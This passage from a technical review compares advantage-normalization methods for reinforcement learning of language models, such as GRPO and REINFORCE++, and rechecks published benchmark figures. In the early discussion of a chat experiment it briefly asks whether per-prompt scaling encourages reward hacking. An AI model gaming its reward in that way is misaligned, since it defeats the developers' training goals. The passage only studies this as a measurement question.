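A smaller effective learning rate would produce similar curves. Suppose rewards vary equally within every group, and differences between prompts make up half of the total variance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation s, while plain REINFORCE++ divides by 1.41s because its divisor also includes the differences between prompts. The average REINFORCE++ update is therefore 71% as large. If differences between prompts make up four-fifths of the variance, it is 45% as large. A share that high is plausible for a learned reward model, whose scores can sit at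 a different level for each prompt. REINFORCE++ would then gain reward and drift from its starting point more slowly, even if per-prompt scaling had no effect on hacking.

The KL penalty may have added to the difference, because GRPO's scaling changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward, while plain REINFORCE++'s scaling does not.

The optimizer removes part of this confound. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana and Simoni, 2026) finds that AdamW, a common version of Adam, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of rewards. But subtracting the batch mean leaves noise in the gradient from differences between prompts. AdamW divides by the typical size of the whole gradient, including that noise, so the useful part of each step can still be smaller.

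Plotting reward against KL, rather than each against training steps, would help separate the two explanations. If GRPO only takes larger steps, both methods should trace the same curve, with GRPO further along it. If per-prompt scaling encourages reward hacking, GRPO should do worse than REINFORCE++ on an independent measure of quality at the same KL.

Dividing the reward gain by the KL is not an adequate substitute, because the first improvements usually require the least KL. Suppose the reward gain equals the square root of the KL under both methods. A run at a KL of 4 has gained 2, or 0.5 per unit of KL, and a run at a KL of 16 has gained 4, or 0.25 per unit. The first run looks twice as efficient, although both are on the same curve.

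In the first version of the paper, Hu came closer to this comparison. On math prompts scored by a private reward model, REINFORCE++ and RLOO both gained more reward than GRPO for the same KL. RLOO doesn't scale its advantages, so this result is evidence against per-prompt scaling but doesn't show that batch normalization is needed. The plotted reward was also the one used for training, so we can't tell from it whether the gains were genuine. In another experiment in that version, with rule-based rewards, REINFORCE++ and GRPO performed about equally well.

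### Memorizing 30 problems

The most striking result comes from a deliberately small training set. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the 30 from AIME 2025. In the last column of the table, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Method | AIME 2024 (training) | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
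| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

After GRPO training, the model's responses averaged about 30 tokens, compared with 425 after REINFORCE++. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that has memorized them can answer without writing out any reasoning. The GRPO model had clearly overfitted. But with one attempt per problem, the REINFORCE++ model did little better on new problems, since 2.5% of 30 problems is less than one. The case that REINFORCE++ generalizes better therefore depends on the results with 16 attempts.

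The figures for REINFORCE++ are hard to reconcile. Sixteen attempts at each of 30 problems make 480 answers, and 2.5% of those is 12. Since 40% of 30 problems is also 12, the model must have solved 12 problems exactly once each. Even if all 30 problems were equally hard, 12 correct answers would fall on 12 different problems only about 9% of the time.

GRPO's 0.4% is odd for a different reason, because solving even one problem in 16 attempts would give 3.3%. A score of 0.4% requires about 120 or more attempts per problem. But with that many attempts, a model that scores 2.5% with one attempt can't score above about 35% with 16, so Hu and colleagues may have sampled the two models differently. GRPO's near-zero score is still believable, because a model can hardly work through an AIME problem in 30 tokens.

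The two models had also memorized different amounts by the final test, when GRPO had learned 95% of the training answers and REINFORCE++ had learned 71%. GRPO learned faster, reaching 100% accuracy on 15 randomly chosen training problems within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ typically took 10 to 20. Testing both at the same training accuracy would show whether REINFORCE++ avoids this kind of overfitting or only reaches it later.

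The divisor alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in speed. Suppose there are eight responses per problem, 71% of all responses are correct, and the model gets one in eight right on a hard problem. GRPO divides that problem's centred rewards by 0.331, while REINFORCE++ divides by 0.454, which makes its update for the problem about 27% smaller. Early in training, the divisor may even make REINFORCE++'s updates larger than GRPO's. If only 10% of responses are correct, REINFORCE++ divides by 0.3, which is less than the standard deviation of any group of eight that contains both correct and incorrect responses. The noisier baseline and the KL penalty probably also slowed REINFORCE++ down.

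### Logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. Puzzles with more people are harder. Hu and colleagues took the task from *Logic-RL*, in which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on puzzles with three to seven people.

REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1% and GRPO 55.7%. GRPO scored slightly higher on puzzles with two or three people, and REINFORCE++ scored higher on those with four or more. With eight people, a size that was not in the training data, REINFORCE++ scored 36% and GRPO 20%. Hu and colleagues changed only the advantage calculation, but in plain REINFORCE++ that calculation includes the batch mean and the KL penalty as well as the divisor.

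Slow training is a less likely explanation for this gap than for the one in the chat experiment. GRPO's reward rose faster at first, but REINFORCE++ levelled off at a higher reward. REINFORCE++ also produced longer responses, at about 1,000 tokens compared with 600. Too high a learning rate can also worsen the final result, so step size could still explain the gap. A GRPO run with a lower learning rate would test this.

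Both scores were also far below what this model can reach. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the same starting model averaged 19% before training and 89% after 3,600 steps with a modified REINFORCE++, with 67% on eight-person puzzles. A six-point gap between two models scoring around 60% may therefore not persist with longer training.

The divisor could plausibly matter on this task because of how Xie and colleagues set the rewards. A response gets 1 for the correct format, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that the program can't read. A well-formatted response therefore scores 3 if correct, −0.5 if wrong and −1 if unreadable. If seven responses to a hard puzzle are wrong and one is unreadable, GRPO gives the unreadable response an advantage of −2.65. It would give the same advantage to a single wrong response among seven correct ones, where the gap in reward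 is 3.5 instead of 0.5. A batch-wide divisor keeps this sevenfold difference. Groups with no correct response are most common on puzzles with many people, which is where GRPO did worst. If Hu and colleagues used the same rewards, per-prompt scaling may have directed some updates at small differences between failures.

Two changes to GRPO that keep its divisor also help mainly on the puzzles with more people. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) tests both on the same seven-billion-parameter model and a three-billion-parameter one. The first change multiplies each token's advantage by 0.7 plus 0.3 times the token's probability, so unlikely tokens lose up to 30% of their weight. The second updates unlikely tokens first and likely tokens afterward. Easy puzzles leave less room for improvement, so any better training method may show its largest gains on the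 hard ones.

Xie and colleagues also compared PPO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO. PPO reached the highest accuracy and reward but trained much more slowly than REINFORCE++, and GRPO did worst. Their modified REINFORCE++ puts the KL penalty in the loss and uses GRPO's formula for it. If they used this version in the comparison, the KL penalty can't explain GRPO's lower results, but the two algorithms still subtract different means and use different divisors. Xie and colleagues trained with a batch size of 8, far below the 1,024 responses that Hu and colleagues use as an example when they argue that batch statistics are nearly constant.

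### Math from a base model

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 of the shorter problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, so unlike the chat experiment, this one kept the number of responses per prompt the same.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.96% | 59.22% | 73.00% |
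| REINFORCE++ | 21.04% | 60.47% | 72.00% |

Hu and colleagues consider AIME and AMC to be outside the training distribution and conclude that REINFORCE++ generalizes better while GRPO shows signs of overfitting. The differences are too small to support this conclusion. The first two columns are labeled pass@8, but the values match average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem. If so, REINFORCE++ got 101 of 480 answers right on AIME and GRPO got 91. All ten extra answers could come from a single problem. On AMC, which has 40 problems, the difference is eight answers out of 640. GRPO's lead on MATH-500 is five problems out of 500.

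By comparison, Ge and colleagues' results with a smaller model on grade-school math varied by about 0.5 to 1.5 points across three seeds. Differences of one or two points between single runs are therefore weak evidence for either method.

### Tool use

The tool-use experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the divisor because it uses REINFORCE++-baseline, which subtracts the same group mean as GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which could run Python code, to solve math problems. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and gave each a reward of 0 or 1. All methods used a token-level loss, so GRPO's division by response length did not affect the comparison. The scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts per problem. HMMT and CMIMC are student math competitions.

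| Test | REINFORCE++-baseline | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.83% | 31.66% | 30.20% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.18% | 21.87% | 21.66% |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.95% | 17.70% | 18.43% |
| HMMT 2025 | 17.91% | 16.97% | 15.00% |
| CMIMC | 25.62% | 24.68% | 23.95% |
| Average | 24.10% | 22.58% | 21.85% |

Hu and colleagues write that REINFORCE++-baseline "consistently outperforms both GRPO and PPO across all benchmarks", but GRPO has the highest score on AIME 2024. AIME 2025 accounts for 70% of the gap in average score between REINFORCE++-baseline and GRPO. Without it, REINFORCE++-baseline averages 23.3% and GRPO averages 22.8%. The two methods differ on AIME 2025 by 51 correct answers out of 960, a difference that could come from two problems with 32 attempts each.

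The setup follows *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), whose authors include Jian Hu. AIME 2025 scores varied a lot in that paper too, from 27% to 35% across four configurations with different training data, tool-call limits and sampling settings. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as earlier support for batch normalization in tool use, but it compares REINFORCE++ only with PPO, so it provides no evidence about per-prompt scaling. At seven billion parameters, the two algorithms reached similar final accuracy, and REINFORCE++ reached it about 300 steps sooner.

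*Agent RL Scaling Law* also describes a filter that discards every group with accuracy above 80% or below 20%. With 16 responses, the remaining groups have between 4 and 12 correct answers, so their standard deviations lie between 0.433 and 0.5. Per-prompt scaling could then change the relative weight of two prompts by at most 15%, and both methods would take steps of almost the same size. Hu and colleagues say they follow that paper's training protocol, but they also cite DAPO's filter, which discards only groups whose rewards are all equal. Under DAPO's filter, the standard deviation can be as low as 0.242, and the relative weight of two prompts can change by a factor of up to about 2.1. If they used the stricter filter, the 1.5-point lead probably reflects the KL term or chance rather than the choice of divisor.

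## Later ablations on mathematical reasoning

The comparisons in *REINFORCE++* always changed something besides the divisor. Several later studies of math training came closer to changing the normalization alone. One, co-authored by Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, favors batch scaling. The others found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

### A study that favors batch scaling

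In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who proposed Dr. GRPO) tested popular training techniques one at a time in a single codebase. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Each training set held 5,000 problems. The easy set came from grade-school math and the lowest level of MATH, and the hard set came from DeepMath. They tested the models on six math benchmarks.

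They first compared GRPO's normalization with that of plain REINFORCE++. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's normalization made training more stable and led to higher accuracy. Plain batch normalization often collapsed when the rewards in a batch were very uneven.

This comparison changes both the mean and the divisor, and the mean is more likely to have caused the collapses. If 95% of the responses in a batch are correct, plain REINFORCE++ gives each wrong response an advantage of −4.36 and each correct one +0.23. When all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, they all get this large negative advantage, and there is no correct response to reinforce. Subtracting the group mean instead would make all eight advantages zero.

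### Why the reward scale seemed to matter

When Zihe Liu and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, plain batch normalization worked well again. They conclude that normalization is sensitive to the reward scale, and suggest that a larger scale changes the standard deviation and therefore the strength of the normalization.

The difference in scale can't be the cause, because standardized advantages are the same on either scale, as in the earlier four-prompt batch. Something else must have differed between the runs.

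A KL penalty inside the reward is a plausible explanation, if the runs used one, because the larger reward scale halves the penalty's relative weight. This would matter most when nearly all responses get the same reward. When 99% of responses are correct, 0/1 rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1, no larger than the penalty on the 1,000-token response in the earlier example.

Any other fixed term in the reward, such as a length penalty, would have a similar effect, and so would a default score. For example, if the code gives 0 to every response that runs out of tokens, that response counts as wrong on the 0/1 scale. On the −1/1 scale it falls halfway between wrong and right, so training discourages it less.

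Clipping and numerical constants are less likely explanations. PPO's clipping uses the normalized advantages, which are the same on both scales. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, but with a standard deviation of 0.3, a constant of 0.0001 makes the advantages on the two scales differ by less than 0.02%.

The remaining possibility is that the gap between the two runs arose by chance. If nothing in the code depended on the scale, the runs differed only in their random samples. Variation that large between otherwise identical runs would cast doubt on the study's other comparisons.

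### Removing or replacing the divisor

Zihe Liu and colleagues next stopped dividing by the standard deviation in batch normalization. This made training more stable and accurate on easy data and made little difference on hard data. Like Hu and colleagues, they attribute the problem to dividing by the tiny standard deviations of groups with nearly equal rewards.

But the divisor they removed came from the batch, so this is the same weakness that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found late in PPO training. The result is evidence against batch scaling on easy data, but it doesn't test per-prompt scaling.

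The mean may have changed too. The paper's text describes a batch mean, but its formula subtracts the mean reward of the responses to a single prompt. If the formula is right, using the per-prompt mean could explain some of the improvement.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trains models to solve math problems with tools, describes a method called RLOO++ that divides leave-one-out advantages by their batch standard deviation, then rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. That is close to the natural spread of 0/1 rewards in a mixed batch. Rescaling by a fixed number doesn't remove the weakness of the division, though, because the advantages keep this size even when the model has nearly solved the training set.

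In their last and cleanest test, Zihe Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean in both cases and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Batch scaling did better on both base models, and they call its advantage "clear". Their evidence is a set of smoothed accuracy curves, with shaded bands that show how much each curve oscillates, not how much results vary between random seeds.

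They think batch scaling helps because it makes the updates smaller, but it does so only if prompts differ enough in difficulty. In the earlier four-prompt batch, the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 0.484, so the lone failure on prompt A gets an advantage of −1.81, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. But if every prompt had a success rate of 95%, the batch standard deviation would be about 0.22, and a lone failure would get −4.0. On easy data, batch scaling can therefore make updates larger than GRPO's.

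Zihe Liu and colleagues combined the group mean and batch standard deviation with a loss that weights all tokens equally. The resulting method, Lite PPO, outperformed GRPO and DAPO on average across the six benchmarks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the divisor, because GRPO averages the loss within each response, while DAPO uses a wider clipping range and discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

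### Larger training runs

Mistral's researchers found no such benefit in an ablation for *Magistral*, their paper on reasoning models. They compared normalizing advantages within a group, normalizing within a minibatch, and not normalizing. Their ablations used one minibatch per batch, so minibatch normalization was the same as batch scaling. The choice of normalization had no significant effect on test performance or on how fast the responses grew longer.

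Mistral's choice of training data reduced the difference that the normalization method could make. Its researchers cut 501,000 math problems to 38,000, partly by removing those that a model almost always solved or never solved in 16 attempts. This made near-deterministic prompts, where the divisor matters most, rarer at the start of training.

Magistral's reward could have had the opposite effect. It gives a correct, well-formatted answer 1.0, plus 0.1 if the model keeps to the user's language. If one of eight correct responses switches languages, per-prompt scaling gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give one wrong answer among seven correct ones. If the ablation used this reward, these exaggerated penalties did no visible harm.

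The largest test comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying which design choices matter as training gets longer. In the main experiments, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on math, with 48 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset and fitted this curve to its average success rate:

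success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" compared per-prompt scaling, batch scaling and mean-only advantages in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. All three performed similarly. The paper adopted batch scaling as "theoretically sound and marginally better".

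The tie between batch scaling and mean-only advantages is unsurprising, because AdamW removes most of the difference in step size. The small constant in AdamW's divisor can interfere with this when gradients are tiny, but Khatri and colleagues set it to only 10⁻¹⁵. The tie with per-prompt scaling is more informative, because only per-prompt scaling changes the relative weights of prompts.

They then combined their preferred choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Switching back to per-prompt scaling gave a ceiling within 0.02 of the other runs, and their margin of error, based on three runs of the full recipe, is also 0.02. Some other choices mattered much more. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the shorter experiments. With the full recipe, increasing the batch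 from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645.

In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Khatri and colleagues list the choices that raised the ceiling and those that made training more efficient, and normalization is on neither list.

Hu and colleagues present ScaleRL as validation of their approach. ScaleRL shows that batch scaling works in very long runs, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours, but not that it works better than per-prompt scaling. The measured difference between the two was marginal in the short runs and within the margin of error in the long ones.

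The long runs are also relevant to the claim that per-prompt scaling causes overfitting. One pass through the training problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours repeated many of them several times. If per-prompt scaling had caused severe overfitting, the success rate on held-out problems should have levelled off noticeably lower.

However, this test could have missed a difference between the normalization methods. The held-out problems resembled the training problems, but Hu and colleagues mostly claim an advantage on problems that differ from the training set. ScaleRL also stops using a prompt once the model's success rate on it reaches 90%, which removes the easy prompts that most concern Hu and colleagues. A margin of two percentage points could also hide a modest effect, such as most of the gaps that Ge and colleagues found in favor of per-prompt scaling.

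Khatri and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the batch at 768 responses. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, with no steady trend. Using 24 prompts per batch instead of 96 made little difference, contrary to Hu and colleagues' worry about less varied batches. However, no run used a single response per prompt.

### A replication with one billion parameters

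Hou's experiment with OLMo-2 1B on grade-school math tested mean-only advantages but not batch scaling. Each run lasted 80 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. Runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so Dr. GRPO's lead could be chance.

Hou also included a variant with only Dr. GRPO's other change, to the division by response length. Dr. GRPO differs from this variant only in removing the division by the standard deviation. The average scores of the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, with Dr. GRPO highest, so removing the standard deviation gained at most four points, and possibly nothing.

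The learning rate mattered much more. Tripling it reduced the final accuracy to 37.2%, and cutting it to about a third left the model at 45.4% after the same number of steps. A poorly chosen learning rate could therefore hide an effect of normalization or produce a difference that looks like one.

Hou also trained the model with a grader that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. The model's improvement was 91% of normal with one seed and 106% with the other. Hou explains that these errors make the expected reward 0.8 times the true reward plus 0.1, and that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels both the scaling and the offset.

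This explanation overstates the divisor's effect. The individual rewards are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink by a factor of 0.8. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, it stays at 0.5, while the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.8. GRPO's average update therefore shrinks by about 20%. Adam can restore the update's size, but it could do the same with mean-only advantages, so the result is not evidence for dividing by the group's standard deviation.

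### Discarding prompts with only wrong answers

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards may contribute little to GRPO's success. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) from Salesforce and the University of Illinois argue that GRPO beats basic REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts on which every response is wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on math with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers −1.

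Basic REINFORCE has no baseline, so it pushes down every response in an all-wrong group and pushes up every response in an all-correct one. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math have all-equal rewards, and the share is higher with four responses. The main variants that Xiong and colleagues tested assign these advantages:

| Variant | Correct response, 1 of 4 correct | Wrong response, 1 of 4 correct | All 4 wrong | All 4 correct |
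|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| REINFORCE with group mean subtracted | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce-Rej (all-equal groups discarded) | +1 | −1 | discarded | discarded |
| Reinforce-Rej with per-prompt divisor | +1.15 | −1.15 | discarded | discarded |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding only the all-wrong groups improved the training reward the most, while discarding only the all-correct groups helped little. Adding the per-prompt divisor to Reinforce-Rej gave almost no further gain.

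That last result was nearly inevitable with four responses per prompt. A mixed group of four is split either evenly or three to one, so its standard deviation can take only two values, which differ by 15%. The experiment therefore can't show what dividing by the standard deviation would do in groups of 16 or 64.

The explanation based on all-wrong prompts is also incomplete. Subtracting the group mean also gives these prompts zero advantage, yet that variant did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. GRPO differs from that variant only in the divisor, but its average test score was 4.2 points higher than basic REINFORCE's. A 15% change in the weights of some groups is unlikely to cause a gap this large, so the runs may have differed in another setting or by chance.

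Reinforce-Rej and GRPO finished almost level. Their average scores on three math benchmarks were 28.5% and 28.4% for the Llama model, and 56.4% and 56.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is interesting because the two methods weight prompts differently. Without a baseline, the discarded groups would have contributed to the average gradient, so discarding them leaves a prompt with a weight of

2 − p³ − (1 − p)³

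where p is its success rate. The weight is 1.75 at a success rate of 50% and 1.14 at 5% or 95%. Reinforce-Rej therefore gives a small gain in success rate on a near-deterministic prompt 0.65 times the weight of the same gain on a 50% prompt. GRPO gives it 1.06 times the weight with groups of four. The two methods have opposite biases but reached nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that moderate changes in these weights matter little.

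### Rewards with more than two values

Three tests from 2026 outside math favor removing GRPO's divisor, although none reports a comparison with batch scaling. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses detailed scores for open-ended answers. The version that only subtracts the mean, with advantages multiplied by a fixed factor of 6, improved faster and reached a higher peak reward than the version with per-prompt scaling. The paper describes the divisor as "often reasonable" for 0/1 rewards but a problem for detailed scores, because it enlarges small differences between them.

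*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express their uncertainty accurately. Removing the divisor raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for accurate uncertainty expression by an average of 0.06 across tasks, which fits the earlier finding that per-prompt scaling distorts probability forecasts. In *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, keeping the divisor made performance fluctuate throughout training.

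### The math studies compared

The table lists the comparison from each math study that comes closest to isolating the divisor.

| Study | Model and data | Prompts × responses | Comparison | Result | Evidence on chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zihe Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B, easy and hard math | 128 × 8 | group or batch divisor, both with group mean | batch better | smoothed curves, no spread across seeds |
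| *Magistral* | Mistral's own models | one minibatch per batch | group, minibatch or no normalization | no significant difference | training and test curves |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B model, Polaris-53K math | 48 × 16 | group or batch divisor in the full recipe | ceilings within 0.02 | three runs of the full recipe |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K | 32 × 8 | standard GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which also changes length division | Dr. GRPO 0.3 and 1.8 points higher | two seeds for Dr. GRPO |
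| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Numina-Math | 1,024 × 4 | Reinforce-Rej with or without group divisor | little difference | smoothed curves |

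## Ablations with length limits, several rewards and retrieval rewards

The divisor had little effect in most of the math ablations, which used a single kind of task with rewards of 0 or 1. It can matter much more when the noise or scale of the rewards varies widely between prompts. The results then favor different divisors, depending on the source of that variation.

### A limit on response length

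In *DLER*, Shih-Yang Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to make reasoning models answer more briefly. They used a simple penalty that gives zero reward to any response that runs past a token limit, however good its reasoning. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level math problems, with a batch size of 512, 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 4,000 tokens. One run used GRPO's per-prompt scaling, and the other subtracted the group mean and divided by the batch's standard deviation, as REINFORCE++-baseline does.

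Responses became shorter in both runs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with per-prompt scaling, but with batch scaling it began to recover after about 100 steps and reached a level about 3 points higher at a similar length. With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, 3 points is about 14 answers out of 480. Testing every 10 steps makes the trend more reliable than a single score, but each curve comes from one training run.

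To explain the gap, they measured the variance of the advantages before training. It was 0.4 with a limit of 4,000 tokens, 0.32 with 8,000, 0.3 with 12,000 and 0.29 with 16,000. They argue that a strict limit makes rewards more variable, which makes GRPO's advantages more biased.

The measurements are probably the variance of GRPO's finished advantages, which is 1 in a group with mixed rewards and 0 in a group with all-equal rewards. They are too large to be the variance of the 0/1 rewards, which can't exceed 0.25, or 0.27 with PyTorch's default divisor. They can't be standard deviations either, because nearly half of the prompts scored zero on all 16 responses early in training, which would keep the average standard deviation below 0.3. If they are advantage variances, their average is the share of mixed groups, and the strictest limit gave more prompts a usable signal (40%) than the loosest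 one (29%).

The mathematical argument also has a problem. It repeats the theorem from *REINFORCE++* and adds that the bias grows with σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, because the average of 1/D grows with σ. But 1/D shrinks as rewards spread out. In a large group, GRPO's advantage is roughly the true advantage divided by σ. For 0/1 rewards, σ is at most 0.5, so a larger σ brings GRPO's advantage closer to the true advantage.

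Step size could also explain the difference between the runs. Batch scaling gives the whole batch a root-mean-square advantage of 1. Under GRPO, with 40% mixed groups, it is √0.4, or 0.63, so the batch-scaled run started with advantages about 1.6 times as large. Adam removes much of this difference, but a GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help test this explanation.

Another possibility is that GRPO reacts too strongly to rare overruns. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to an easy prompt are correct and the other hits the length limit. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87, compared with −1 for a failure on an evenly split prompt. Batch scaling reduces the ratio between the two from 3.9 to 1.9.

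Batch scaling alone did not recover all of the lost accuracy. The full DLER recipe also raises the upper clipping limit and replaces groups whose rewards are all equal. The resulting 7B model wrote responses 69% shorter on average than the original model's and was at least as accurate on all five math benchmarks. Replacing the all-equal groups would also have removed the difference in step size described above, but Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues did this only in batch-scaled training.

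### Several rewards added together

In a later paper, *GDPO*, Shih-Yang Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that removing the per-prompt divisor did serious damage in one experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools, with four responses per prompt and two rewards. The format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the reference. The table shows results on a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

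| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO on the sum of the rewards | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| The same without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The paper attributes the 0% to unstable training, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific mechanism. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between groups. It leaves the balance between format and correctness within a group unchanged, because it divides their sum by a single number. Suppose the four responses to one prompt are equally correct and two have the right format, so their mean-only advantages are ±0.5. On another prompt, all four have the same format, but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3, so the advantages are ±3. Without the division, the first prompt, where only format varies, has one-sixth of the second's influence per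 response. GRPO, which does divide, gives both prompts advantages of ±1.

*SAW* (2026) provides some indirect support. In GRPO training on the same kind of task, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. When responses to a prompt are equally correct, only the format reward can distinguish them, and per-prompt scaling turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

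A weak format signal alone would have left compliance near its starting level of 4.74%. Compliance instead fell to zero, so training must have favored badly formatted responses, perhaps because they happened to score better on correctness at first.

Batch scaling would preserve the six-to-one ratio, so REINFORCE++-baseline might have failed too. But the failed run also had unusually large advantages, because the summed reward spans seven points and nothing scaled it down. A batch-wide divisor would have fixed that part of the problem.

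GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) handles the rewards' ranges by normalizing each reward separately, subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation, before adding the results. The next table shows the effect on a group containing every combination of format and correctness.

| Response | Format reward | Correctness reward | Mean-only | GRPO | GDPO, before its last step |
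|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 3 | +3.5 | +1.15 | +2 |
| Correct, wrong format | 0 | 3 | +2.5 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Incorrect, right format | 1 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Incorrect, wrong format | 0 | −3 | −3.5 | −1.15 | −2 |

Under the first two rules, correctness counts six times as much as format. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that, in general, components with high variance can dominate if normalization comes after the rewards are summed. GDPO makes the two rewards count equally, which is also a choice of weights, so a developer who cares more about correctness has to scale up the normalized advantage for correctness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can interfere with each other.

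GDPO's last step normalizes the summed advantages across the batch. Their mean is already zero, so this only divides them by the batch's standard deviation. With two unrelated rewards that both vary within every group, the standard deviation is about √2, and with ten it is about √10, so the step keeps advantages from growing as developers add rewards. It doesn't change the balance between rewards or prompts. Some training runs failed to converge without it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces this standard deviation with another batch-wide divisor and shows that the change multiplies the whole clipped gradient by one number. It claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that the replacement generally improves on GDPO.

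Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues present GDPO mainly as a way to preserve information. With two responses and two 0/1 rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better response leads by one point or two, while GDPO doubles them when it leads by two. They also state, incorrectly, that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalized values cancel exactly.

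In the math experiments, both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so unequal ranges can't explain the results. GDPO still beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 6.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. It also kept responses within the limit more reliably. With the larger model, 0.2% of its AIME responses exceeded the limit, compared with 2.1% for GRPO.

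Scaling each reward per prompt should produce this stricter compliance. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct and one is too long. GRPO divides the summed reward by its standard deviation, so the length violation contributes about −1.7 to that response's advantage. GDPO divides the length reward by its own, smaller standard deviation, so the contribution is −3.87, or about −2.7 after dividing by √2. Here the extra weight on near-deterministic outcomes helps enforce a rule that the model already follows most of the time. The accuracy gain is harder to explain, because GDPO changes both the per-reward scaling and the batch-wide step.

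### Two tasks in one batch

The same problem arises when each prompt has only one reward but different tasks use different scales. For example, a batch might contain two math prompts, scored 0 or 1, and two writing prompts, scored 0 or 10, with eight responses to each prompt. Each task has a medium prompt, on which four responses succeed, and a hard prompt, on which one succeeds. The table gives the advantage of a successful response.

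| Method | Math, medium | Math, hard | Writing, medium | Writing, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | +0.50 | +0.88 | +5.00 | +8.75 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | +0.17 | +0.29 | +1.66 | +2.90 |
| REINFORCE++ | −0.20 | −0.20 | +2.31 | +2.31 |
| GRPO | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| Group mean, one divisor per task | +1.18 | +2.06 | +1.18 | +2.06 |

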